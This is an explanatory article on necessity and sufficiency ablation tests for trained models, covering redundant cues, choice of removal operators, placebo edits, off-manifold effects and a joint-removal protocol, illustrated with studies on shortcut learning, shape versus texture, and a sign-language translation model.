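# Necessity and sufficiency tests that remove several cues at once

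## Why removing one cue at a time can mislead

Necessity and sufficiency tests are experiments for finding out which properties of an input, such as a photograph or a prompt, affect a trained model's output. The experimenter edits the input, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. The simplest tests remove one property at a time, which works well enough when the properties act separately. But when either of two properties would produce the same answer alone, removing just one changes nothing, and the experimenter may conclude that the model uses neither. Tests that remove several properties at once can catch this error, but they require more runs and more careful interpretation.

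A cue is any property of the input that could influence the model's output. In a photograph of a car, the car's shape is a cue to what kind of car it is. The street behind it is also a cue if most training photographs of that kind of car showed it in a street. In a prompt, a cue might be a single phrase. Machine-learning papers often call cues "features", and use "shortcut" for a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere.

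Ablation means removing or neutralising a cue while leaving the rest of the input unchanged. For example, painting the street a uniform grey ablates the background. A model relies on a cue when its output depends on that cue, and this reliance is always relative to a set of inputs and a way of removing the cue. A model might depend on the background only when the car is small and blurred, and it might react differently when the street is painted grey than when it is replaced with a photograph of another place.

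### Necessity and sufficiency

N is the full list of suspected cues, and f(S) is the model's output when only the cues in the set S remain in the input. A leave-one-out test of cue A compares f(N) with the output after removing A alone. If the output changes, A is necessary in that context. A keep-one test removes every listed cue except A and compares f(N) with f({A}). If the output stays the same, but changes once A is removed as well, A is sufficient. If it doesn't change even then, something outside the list is producing the answer.

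Formal definitions in the literature are similar but differ in important ways. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) proves that a feature is necessary for a prediction exactly when changing that feature alone to at least one other value changes the prediction. An experimenter who tries only one replacement value can therefore miss a necessary cue. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) treats necessity and sufficiency as matters of degree. It measures necessity by how often changing one feature alone changes the output, and sufficiency by how rarely the output changes when that feature is held fixed and all the others are varied.

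*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses a stricter standard. It defines necessity and sufficiency for sets of features, and replaces removed features with values drawn from a reference distribution. A set is necessary only if removing it brings the average prediction close to the baseline, which is the average prediction with every feature removed. The leave-one-out test measures necessity in a weaker sense, in which any change in the output shows that the removed feature was necessary in that context.

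Three toy models with two cues, A and B, show how the tests can go wrong. In the table below, 1 means the model gives the answer in question and 0 means it does not. The third model adds 3 points for A and 2 for B, and gives the answer if the score is at least 3.

| Cues left in the input | "A and B" | "A or B" | Weighted sum, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 (score 5) |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 (score 3) |
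| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 (score 2) |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 (score 0) |

When either cue is enough to produce the answer ("or"), both leave-one-out tests show no effect and both keep-one tests succeed. The results reverse when the answer needs both cues ("and"), because removing either cue destroys the answer and neither cue produces it alone. This reversal is unavoidable with only two cues, since removing A is the same edit as keeping only B. With three or more cues, the two tests use different edits.

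The "or" column is the simplest case of redundancy, also called overdetermination. B becomes necessary only once A is removed, which is called conditional necessity. No leave-one-out test can detect this, however many inputs the experimenter uses.

With the weighted sum, A passes both tests and B passes neither, even though B contributes 2 of the 5 points, because B's points never change the outcome at this threshold. With the same weights, a threshold of 2 would give the results in the "or" column, and a threshold of 5 would give those in the "and" column. A test that records only the final answer can therefore miss a cue that a test of the underlying score would detect.

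Combining necessity and sufficiency into a more elaborate measure also helps little if the measure is applied to single cues. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on explaining predictions from time series, defines the probability of necessity of a part of the input as how often removing that part changes the prediction, among cases where keeping it alone preserves the prediction. For A in the "or" model, with both cues present at the start, this probability is zero. The matching probability of sufficiency is undefined, because it covers only cases where removing the part changes the prediction, and under "or" there are none. Under "and", the probability of necessity is undefined and the probability of sufficiency is zero. Taken as a pair, A and B are both necessary and sufficient in either model, which is correct but does not tell the models apart.

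### From logic to trained networks

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, pointed out this problem in two earlier methods, which scored each feature by how much the prediction moved when that feature alone became unknown. Their example is the expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value alone leaves the result certain to be 1, so both values look irrelevant, which is false. If both are hidden and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance of a result of 1 drops to three quarters. Learning either value restores certainty, and learning the other then adds nothing. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's remedy was to examine every subset of the features, though they acknowledged the computational burden, since the number of subsets doubles with each added feature.

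Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) illustrate the same failure in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* with a very small neural network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 does not change the output. The gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, is also zero there, so replacing deletions with smaller changes does not solve the problem.

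Toy cases do not show how large the error is in a network trained on images. UrbanCars is a useful benchmark for measuring it. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* to study models that learn several shortcuts at once. Each image has a car in the centre, a background, and another object on the right. The model must decide whether the car is an "urban" type, such as a sedan, or a "country" type, such as a truck. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include fireplugs and stop signs. Country backgrounds include forest roads and field roads, and country objects include cows and horses. In the training images, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in about 90% of the images and neither in only 0.25%. The test images contain all combinations equally often, so the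 experimenter can see what happens when the cues mislead.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, rebuilt this benchmark and trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on it. Averaged over three training runs, the network's accuracy was 98.5% on images weighted in the proportions of the training set. Accuracy fell by 8.3 points when the background conflicted with the label, 10.1 points when the co-occurring object did, and 61.4 points when both did, far more than the 18.4-point sum of the two single losses.

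If the losses from the single conditions simply added up, accuracy on the doubly conflicting images would be about 80%. It is actually 37.1%, which is below chance for two classes. Li and colleagues' ResNet-50 showed the same pattern, losing 15.3 and 11.2 points in the single conditions and 69.2 points in the joint one. The single losses differ somewhat between the two studies, but the joint loss exceeds their sum by almost the same amount, 43.0 points in Alavi's figures and 42.7 in the original.

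These numbers also show why a statement about reliance must specify a set of inputs, since the network's reliance on the background varies with the inputs tested. When the object agrees with the car, a conflicting background lowers the network's score by 8.3 points. When the object conflicts, a conflicting background lowers the score by 51.3 points beyond the drop caused by the object alone.

This experiment reverses the cues instead of removing them. A country road behind a sedan is therefore evidence for the wrong answer, not just missing evidence for the right one. The gaps also compare different groups of images, not the same image before and after an edit. UrbanCars is not a pure case of "or", since each single conflict lowers accuracy somewhat. An experimenter who ran only the single tests would have learned that both cues matter, and been misled only about how much.

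A small worked case of Alavi's has no such warning sign. Suppose that the genuine content of an input contributes 1 to a model's score and two shortcuts contribute 0.8 each, and that the model is right whenever the total is above zero. The total is 2.6. Reversing one shortcut turns its 0.8 into −0.8 and leaves a total of 1, so the answer stands. Reversing both gives −0.6, and the answer flips. (Removing both would leave 1 and the right answer, so the choice between reversal and removal can decide the result.)

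With more cues, a test that removes one at a time can miss nearly all of them. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small images carrying eight artificial cues, among them a patch in the corner, a colour tint and a border. Randomising any one cue rarely changed the answer, because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five training runs, a test that counted changed answers found none of the cues. A test that measured how far the score moved found all eight. This is the table's weighted-sum case with more cues, and it suggests that recording scores is worth the small effort wherever the model provides them. Recording scores does not help with true saturation, as in Shrikumar and colleagues' network, where removing one cue leaves the output itself unchanged.

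### The Whac-A-Mole finding

Redundant cues make models harder to repair as well as harder to test. Li and colleagues found that suppressing one shortcut in training often made models more vulnerable to another. One of the methods they tried, SUBG, resamples the training images using labels that mark the shortcut. Given labels for the background only, it turned a background loss of 14.6 points into a gain of 1.3, but the loss from conflicting objects grew from 11.3 points to 36.4. With labels for the object only, the loss from conflicting backgrounds grew from 15.4 points to 60.2. All four label-based methods in the comparison showed this pattern when they had labels for one cue, but reduced both losses when they had labels for both.

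The effect also appears in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that was not assembled to demonstrate it. Li and colleagues noticed that many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Laying a similar watermark over every test photograph cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. When they trained a model's last layer on images with altered textures, to weaken its reliance on texture, the watermark pushed the model slightly more strongly towards the answer "carton". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, worked with backgrounds and more varied watermarks and found that models depended more on the background. They infer that removing a cue without knowing which cues are strong may make a model rely more on a strong one. This is plausible, but their comparison of training sets does not test it directly.

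Removing one cue can make a model fail on images where another cue conflicts, even if the model gives that other cue no more weight than before. Alavi's analysis of a simplified linear model shows how. Suppose the car's shape counts for 2, the background for 3 and the object for 4, and the model is right when the score is positive. On an image where only the object conflicts, the score is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, so the model is right. If it is retrained to ignore the background, the score becomes 2 − 4 = −2, and it is wrong. The weight on the object is still 4, but the background, which happened to agree with the shape, no longer helps to offset it. In general, suppressing an agreeing cue makes the model fail on a group of images exactly when that group's score was positive but no larger than the cue's contribution. In Alavi's experiments on deep networks with four artificial cues, 97.6% of the statistically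 significant changes in accuracy went in the direction this rule predicts. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though it does not rule out that some training methods also increase the weight on the conflicting cue.

Retraining changes the model, whereas ablation edits only the input. In both, a cue's effect while other cues are present is a poor guide to its effect once they are gone. An experimenter with a list of suspected cues therefore has to ask whether the model uses any of them, which ones it uses, and in what combination. Leave-one-out tests that find no effect for any cue do not settle even the first question.

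## Choosing the cues and a way to remove them

Before running a test, the experimenter has to decide which cues to list, which to treat as a unit, and what edit counts as removing them. These decisions can change the result. A weak edit can cause the test to miss a cue that the model uses, and a destructive one can make the model seem to depend on a cue it doesn't use.

### Listing and grouping cues

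Candidate cues can come from knowledge of the task or from the training data, where Li and colleagues noticed the watermark on ImageNet's cartons. Another method is to train a second model on only part of the input. This is common in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, false or neither. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained the language model RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label 70% of the time on SNLI, a widely used dataset, compared with 91% for a model trained on both sentences. The hypotheses must therefore contain cues to the label, but the model trained on both sentences may not use them.

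Some cues are so entangled that the experimenter has to remove or keep them as one cue group. In *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs*, Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues (2026) grouped cues by input channel. Their model translates videos of American Sign Language into English and receives the hands, the face and the upper-body pose as separate channels, so they could mask one or more of them. Masking the face removes raised eyebrows along with everything else the face expresses. If the translation changes, the model relies on the face, but the test cannot show which part of the face mattered. The channels may also overlap, since the upper-body pose can partly reveal where the hands are even when the hand channel is masked.

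The grouping also affects which redundancies a test can find. Signers typically mark a conditional sentence with both the sign IF and raised eyebrows. If the hands and the face are separate groups, removing either one leaves the other marker in place, so a leave-one-out test may show no effect. Removing both markers as one group would show that the model relies on them, but not how much it relies on each. An experimenter who suspects that two cues duplicate each other can first put them in one group, then split it if removing the group changes the output.

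Researchers must define broad cues such as "shape" and "texture" before removing them, and their definitions differ. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines shape as spatial arrangement and contours, down to the level of an object's parts, and texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat. The outline of one brick in a wall might count as shape under the first definition and as texture under the second.

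### Ways to remove a cue

The method of removal is called an operator. The common ones fall into five types.

| Operator | What the experimenter does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Takes the words or image patches out of the input | Many image networks cannot process an image with a hole in it |
| Mask | Covers the cue with a flat colour or a placeholder word | The cover is itself an unusual pattern |
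| Blur or scramble | Smooths fine detail or rearranges parts of the image | Part of the cue survives, and other cues may suffer |
| Resample | Swaps in the matching part of another input | The replacement may carry the same cue, or the opposite one |
| Reverse | Swaps in a cue that points to a wrong answer | The edit adds evidence against the right answer |

As Alavi's worked case showed, the result can depend on whether cues are removed or reversed. Another additive vote, again correct whenever the total is above zero, lets us compare the two methods at each step. The true feature contributes 3 and two shortcuts contribute 2 each. Removing a shortcut changes its contribution to 0, and reversing it changes its contribution to −2.

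| Shortcuts edited | Score after removal | Score after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| One | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | −1 |

The model stays correct after both removals but not after both reversals, and both results describe it accurately. Removal is the right test of whether the model can answer correctly without the shortcuts, and reversal is the right test of whether misleading shortcuts can make it answer incorrectly.

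Resampling mixes the two. If each shortcut's replacement is equally likely to agree or disagree with the right answer, the score is 7 a quarter of the time, 3 half the time and −1 a quarter of the time. The average is 3, the same as after removal, but the model is now wrong on a quarter of the inputs. The experimenter therefore needs to report the possible replacements and how often each occurred.

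Zero is neutral by definition in this toy model, but nobody knows in advance which filling is neutral in a trained network. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) list black, random colours, noise and blur among the usual fillings for a removed image region, and see no clear justification for any of them. They tested eight fill colours with LIME, a method that scores image regions by switching them on and off. On a ResNet-50, the top-scoring regions for different colours overlapped hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. A result that holds under only one filling is therefore weak evidence about the cue.

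*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared five operators for removing words from text, using two language models. Each operator removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of each text, so any difference in accuracy came from the operator. The best two were replacing each removed word with a special mask token and blocking the model's attention to it. The better of these beat the third-best operator by up to 5.5 percentage points. Drawing plausible replacement words from another language model and averaging the predictions regularly did more than 10 points worse than the best operator, possibly because a plausible word adds evidence of its own, which makes the edit partly a reversal.

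The best-known reversal test in vision uses cue-conflict images, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, for example a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as ResNet-50, tended to choose the texture class, whereas people tended to choose the shape class. Burgert and colleagues object that a network may follow a cue in these images because it is more conspicuous, even if the network depends little on that cue in ordinary photographs. They also point out that the borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image. Kim and colleagues add that many of these images are hard to recognise. When networks could choose from their full list of classes, they named the shape class in only 4% of cases on average and the texture class in 21%.

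### Checking what the edit removes

An edit should remove its target cue and leave the others intact. Failing at either matters more when cues are redundant. If a trace of the target survives, it may be enough to preserve the answer, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the cue is unnecessary. If the edit also damages a backup cue, the output may change even though removing the target alone would have had no effect.

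Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape several image edits preserved, using 800 ImageNet photographs. They combined two measures of fine detail into a texture score and two measures of how well edges matched the original into a shape score. A score of 1 means that the edit left the property intact. Bilateral filtering, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, gave a texture score of 0.52 and a shape score of 0.80. A box blur removed more of both, lowering the texture score to 0.19 and the shape score to 0.36. Shuffling the squares of a 6-by-6 grid lowered the shape score to 0.18 but left the texture score at 1.00.

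The perfect texture score for shuffling does not rule out added fine detail, such as new edges where shuffled squares meet, because the two texture measures cannot go above 1. The shape scores can drop sharply even when the object remains fully recognisable, as they did when Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, moved an image sideways by five pixels. Such scores are useful for confirming that an edit affects the intended property, but they do not measure how much useful information it destroys.

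### Placebo edits

A placebo edit disturbs the input about as much as the ablation does but leaves the cue in place. If the placebo changes the output as much as the ablation, the experimenter has no evidence that the cue matters.

Burgert and colleagues made a control for patch shuffling that separates the effect of moving the patches from the effect of the grid lines that shuffling creates. They shuffled an image, copied the two-pixel-wide borders between the shuffled squares, and laid these borders over the original image. The result has the same grid lines as the shuffled version, but the rest of the picture stays in place. With an 8-by-8 grid, the lines alone reduced a standard ResNet-50 to 0.540 of its original accuracy, while full shuffling reduced it to 0.069.

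| Network, 8-by-8 grid | Grid lines only | Full shuffling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.540 | 0.069 | 0.471 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.554 | 0.344 | 0.210 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 0.911 | 0.347 | 0.564 |

The placebo also changes the comparison between networks. ConvNeXtV2 and the ResNet-50 with modern training look equally sensitive to shuffling if the experimenter compares the shuffled images with the originals. But relative to the placebo, ConvNeXtV2 loses more than twice as much as the ResNet-50, because the lines alone hardly affect ConvNeXtV2.

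This placebo is imperfect because lines drawn across an object slightly interrupt its contours, so part of the damage they cause is a real loss of shape. Burgert and colleagues also ran it only for grids of 2, 4 and 8 squares a side, whereas their main test of local shape used 6. The size of the artefact in that test must lie between the results for 4 and 8, which are 0.809 and 0.540 for the standard ResNet-50.

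### Edits of comparable strength

When an experimenter ranks cues by importance, the cue removed with the harsher edit will tend to rank higher. This problem is the main issue in a dispute over whether CNNs rely more on shape or texture.

Burgert and colleagues tested networks and people on 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories. They suppressed local shape by shuffling the cells of a 6-by-6 grid, texture by bilateral filtering, and colour by converting the image to grey. The standard ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy when local shape was suppressed, 80% when texture was suppressed and 92% when colour was removed. People kept 76% when local shape was suppressed and 98% when texture was. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. A ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62% when local shape was suppressed,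 so the weakness depends at least partly on training.

A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence, which may have made the network look more robust than it usually is. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, an average of 62% of accuracy remained after texture suppression and 24% after local shape suppression. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of classes, although the gap was smaller.

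Jiang and colleagues object that the two edits were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues' own scores are consistent with this, since bilateral filtering left about half of the texture while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared edits that made the categories equally hard to tell apart. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and found the directions in this feature space that best separate the 16 categories in the clean images. They then projected the edited images into the same space and calculated

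J = S_B / (S_W + ε)

where S_B measures how far the category averages lie from the overall average, S_W measures how far the images lie from their own category's average, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both are sums of squared distances over all the images. The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is the share of this separability that an edit destroys:

SDI = 1 − J_edited / J_clean

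For example, if J falls from 2 to 0.5, the SDI is 0.75. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy when texture was the target than when shape was. Burgert and colleagues found the opposite order.

The matching was not the only change, however. Jiang and colleagues replaced patch shuffling with grid distortion, which warps the image smoothly and creates no borders between patches. They also used Gaussian blur in place of bilateral filtering. Before doing any matching, they tried both new edits at one representative strength, with these results:

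| Network | Accuracy kept under blur (texture) | Accuracy kept under distortion (shape) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |

Blur was already the more damaging edit for four of the five networks, so most of the reversal may come from the new operators and their chosen strengths, with the SDI changing the order only for EfficientNet. The switch to Gaussian blur probably does not explain the reversal by itself, because Burgert and colleagues also tried Gaussian blur, together with rotating the patches instead of shuffling them, and found broadly the same pattern as before. Both of their shape edits cut the image into patches, and the placebo results show that the resulting lines can do considerable damage, so the patch borders are plausibly part of the explanation.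 Placing patch shuffling and bilateral filtering on the SDI scale, with the same networks, would separate the effect of matching from the effect of the new operators.

The SDI is also limited because it measures how well hand-designed features separate the categories, and a network may use quite different information. Jiang and colleagues fitted the feature space to the same 800 clean images that supply the baseline, which probably makes the clean categories look more separable than they are. Three other measures of separability gave broadly similar trends. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the edits, models, images and features they used.

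Kim and colleagues instead made images that show only a shape or only a texture, choosing classes that people and networks could recognise well from that cue. They scored each network by how high it ranked the right class, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on. Texture accounted for 0.49 of a ResNet-50's combined score, against 0.77 on the older cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues note that this ratio can hide large differences in ability, because a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They therefore also report the two scores separately.

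In these studies, ResNet-50 is sensitive to both shape and texture, but the results do not establish which matters more. To rank cues, researchers should test each edit at several strengths and check whether the ranking holds with a different operator. Testing only whether the model uses a cue does not require matched strengths, but it still requires a placebo.

### Why removing more cues can do more damage

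Edited inputs can be off-manifold, meaning so unlike the training data that the model responds to their strangeness. Jain and colleagues blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs. With half of each image gone, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes, including "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which resemble a pattern of black squares. Its predictions soon changed even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was missing, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones.

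Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a medical example. A network correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. They found that the severity of this bias correlates strongly with the share of the input removed. They measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class c on edited inputs, P_edited(c), and on clean ones, P_clean(c):

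bias = Σ P_edited(c) × log(P_edited(c) / P_clean(c))

The sum runs over all classes and equals zero when the two sets of frequencies match. If a model divides its answers equally between two classes on clean inputs and 90 to 10 on edited ones, the bias is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). A low value does not guarantee the edit is harmless, because errors in opposite directions can leave the overall frequencies unchanged. Removing a real cue can also legitimately shift the frequencies, so it is better to measure the bias with random removals of the same size.

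This growth in damage is a particular problem for tests of redundancy, which compare removing several cues together with removing each one alone. The joint edit usually alters more of the input. Suppose that two edits each cover 10% of an image and do no harm, but that covering 20% changes the network's output. Removing both cues then changes the output even if the network uses neither, and the result looks exactly like the "or" pattern. A placebo as extensive as the joint edit can reveal this error, but placebos matched to the single edits cannot. Such damage can build up quickly. In the grid-line placebo, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 5% with a 2-by-2 grid, 19% with a 4-by-4 grid and 46% with an 8-by-8 grid.

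With some models, the experimenter can avoid most of the problem by choosing a better operator. Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, so the experimenter can drop patches without replacing them. Jain and colleagues found that a vision transformer mostly kept its original predictions even when large parts of the image were dropped this way. Sridhar and colleagues' tumour detector was also a vision transformer, but they blacked out patches instead of dropping them. Built-in support for missing data can also make the bias worse, as it did on two tabular medical datasets with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees.

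Other remedies change the model or its outputs. Hase and colleagues trained language models on ordinary texts together with copies that had most of their words removed. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on ablated texts improved by up to 22.9 points. Sridhar and colleagues add a linear correction to the outputs without changing the network, which often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. They fit the correction so that predictions on ablated inputs match those on clean inputs. In a test of a particular cue, fitting the correction on inputs that lack that cue is risky because the correction could cancel the effect being tested. Fitting it on random removals reduces this risk.

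### Retraining without the cues

Another response to off-manifold damage is to train a new model on inputs that already lack the cues, so that the test inputs resemble its training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with a constant colour. A ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs got 0.5% of the altered ones right, compared with 76.68% of clean ones. Training new networks on altered photographs raised accuracy on such photographs to 63.53%.

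Hooker and colleagues argue that without retraining, an experimenter cannot tell whether accuracy falls because information is missing or because the inputs are unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues reply that for a given trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the change in output, and that a model trained on the altered inputs would be a different model. They still consider unfamiliar inputs a problem because the model's response to them depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. If a mask token never appeared in training, for example, the model has not learned from the data how to respond to it.

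Retraining therefore shows what a new model could learn from the remaining input, whereas ablation tests what the existing model uses. Even if the new model does well without a cue, the existing one may depend on that cue completely. A new model that does no better than chance is stronger evidence about the existing one, because the remaining input then probably contains nothing useful that this kind of network can learn. In that case, the existing model's success must depend on what the experimenter removed.

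Redundancy can also mislead when a new model is trained without a cue. If another cue carries the same information, the model can learn that one instead, and its accuracy will not fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until a whole set of redundant inputs is removed, and they recommend testing several levels of removal to find where it does.

The reverse experiment, training a model on the suspected cue alone, has the same limitation. Srikanth and Rudinger's hypothesis-only model did fairly well, which showed that a model could ignore the premise. To find out whether the model trained on both sentences did so, they rewrote the premise in 600 examples so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis, which contained the suspected cues, as it was. A model relying only on those cues would have kept its old answer and been wrong. The full model was right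 in 75% to 90% of cases for most types of change, but in only 42% when the correct label went from "neither" to "true". It clearly used the premise, though less reliably for that change. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and concludes that full models may still rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

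Retraining can also introduce a new cue. If the experimenter cuts an object out of each photograph, the hole has the object's outline, and a new model can learn to predict the label from that outline. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this problem and a partial remedy from earlier work. The remedy fills the hole with noisy values estimated from the surrounding pixels to make the outline harder to detect. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the structure of the data affects retraining scores independently of the model under study. An experimenter can reduce the risk of introducing a new cue by removing regions of the same shape and position from every class, as long as these regions cover the original cue.

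## Removing cues together and keeping one at a time

Once the experimenter has a list of cues and a way to remove each one, they can choose which combinations to test. Removing only one cue at a time misses redundancy, but testing every combination soon requires too many runs. As a compromise, the basic protocol runs the model on the full input, with each cue removed individually, with some groups of cues removed together, with only one cue kept at a time, and with every listed cue removed.

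### What each condition adds

| Condition | Number for k cues | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Full input | 1 | The baseline for the other conditions |
| One cue removed | k | Whether the cue is necessary while the others are present |
| A chosen group removed | 1 per group | Whether the cues in the group back each other up |
| One cue kept | k | Whether the cue is sufficient without the others |
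| All listed cues removed | 1 | What the model does without any of them |

With k cues and g chosen groups, the protocol has 2k + 2 + g conditions. Two cues need only four, because removing one is the same as keeping the other. With three cues, the eight conditions already cover every combination, leaving no further groups to choose. The protocol saves work only with four or more cues. Four cues take 10 of the 16 possible conditions, and ten cues take 22 of 1,024, or 67 if the experimenter also removes every pair. Placebo edits add more runs.

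The choice of which cues to remove together matters most when cues work in combination. Suppose a model gives an answer whenever the input contains both A and B, or both C and D. Removing any one cue leaves one pair complete, so the answer doesn't change. Keeping only one cue loses the answer, because no cue is enough alone. Removing A and C together breaks both pairs and loses the answer, while removing A and B together leaves C and D in place and preserves it. Only joint removals like these reveal the two pairs. If several cues are each sufficient alone, keeping one cue at a time will identify all of them.

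It is easy to leave out the condition with everything removed, but the keep-one results are hard to interpret without it. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, use it to sort test questions by whether models need the picture, the text, either one or both. They estimate the probability of a correct answer with the picture alone (p_v), the text alone (p_t) and neither (p_0), and score redundancy as

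min(p_v, p_t) − p_0

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with either the picture or the text alone. If it is right 25% of the time with neither, the redundancy score is 0.65, and each source can replace the other. If it is right 90% of the time with neither, the score is zero, and the model needs neither source. The keep-one results are the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues take their probabilities from a statistical model fitted to the answers of many AI models, so their scores describe the questions rather than any particular model. The same subtraction also works for a single model.

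The instructions should stay the same when the cues are removed. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.1, a language model that accepts images, answered visual questions without the image. Its accuracy fell in most categories when an added instruction told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. An experimenter who adds such an instruction changes two things at once, so the result is no longer a clean baseline for the other conditions.

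Training a separate model on each cue is no substitute for the keep-one tests, as Srikanth and Rudinger's hypothesis-only model showed. *Knowledge-Guided Multimodal Reasoning over Interacting Streams for Video-Level Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) describes a system that uses language, vision and audio to recognize signs of hesitancy. Models trained on a single channel all scored between 0.551 and 0.557 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. Adding channels brought no clear gain, so the channels seem to carry overlapping information. But a model trained on all three depended on them unequally. It scored 0.574 with all three present, 0.555 without vision and 0.498 without language. Removing audio raised the score slightly, to 0.596.

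### A sign-language model without its face, hands or body

The study of American Sign Language by Karabüklü and colleagues includes most of the protocol. Their test set has 1,275 videos covering nine linguistic phenomena, among them numbers, fingerspelling and negation. Each video comes with two English sentences that differ only in the phenomenon under test, such as a film starting at 7 or at 8. Karabüklü and colleagues did not score the model's own translations in the main test. They measured how surprising the model finds each sentence s, given the video F:

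S(s) = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1), F)

x_1 to x_n are the bytes of the sentence's text. The model is right on a video when the correct sentence has the lower surprisal, and its accuracy is the share of videos it gets right. A model with no information and no preference between the sentences would score 0.50.

Karabüklü and colleagues ran the full input and eight ablations, greying out parts of the video frames to mask the face and hands. If the face, the hands and the body pose count as three cue groups, five of the ablations belong to the basic protocol. The other three mask only part of the face, with or without the hands. The study lacks two of the protocol's conditions, the one that removes only the body and the one that removes everything.

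The results for numbers, based on 119 videos, are an example of such a table. The last column gives the share of above-chance accuracy that remains, (accuracy − 0.50) / (0.87 − 0.50).

| Input left | Accuracy | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.87 | 100% |
| All but the eyes and eyebrows | 0.82 | 86% |
| All but the mouth | 0.78 | 76% |
| Hands and body (no face) | 0.77 | 73% |
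| Hands only | 0.75 | 68% |
| Face and body (no hands) | 0.61 | 30% |
| Face only | 0.55 | 14% |
| Body pose only | 0.55 | 14% |

Masking the face lowers the score by 10 points, so on some videos the model needs the face even though the hands are visible. Most of this drop seems to come from hiding the mouth. Karabüklü and colleagues suggest that signers sometimes mouth a word to clarify which sign they mean. This would help the model even where the hands are the main cue.

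Masking the hands lowers accuracy by 26 points, and the face and body together do not make up for the loss. The hands alone preserve about two thirds of the above-chance accuracy, so they are sufficient for much of the model's success but not all of it. The face alone and the body alone both give an accuracy of 0.55, which is not clearly different from chance with so few videos. Any information about hand position in the body pose evidently does little to help the model identify which number the signer means.

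If the body were a backup for the face, removing both should lower the score much more than removing the face alone. Removing both lowers it by 12 points, compared with 10 for the face alone, so the body is at most a weak backup. No condition removed only the body, so the results don't show how much the body contributes while the face is visible.

The face does not seem to be a backup for the hands either. Masking it lowers accuracy by 10 points when the hands are visible and by 6 when they are masked, whereas masking a backup should lower accuracy more when the hands are masked. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because accuracy with the hands masked is 0.61 and can fall only 11 points before it reaches chance.

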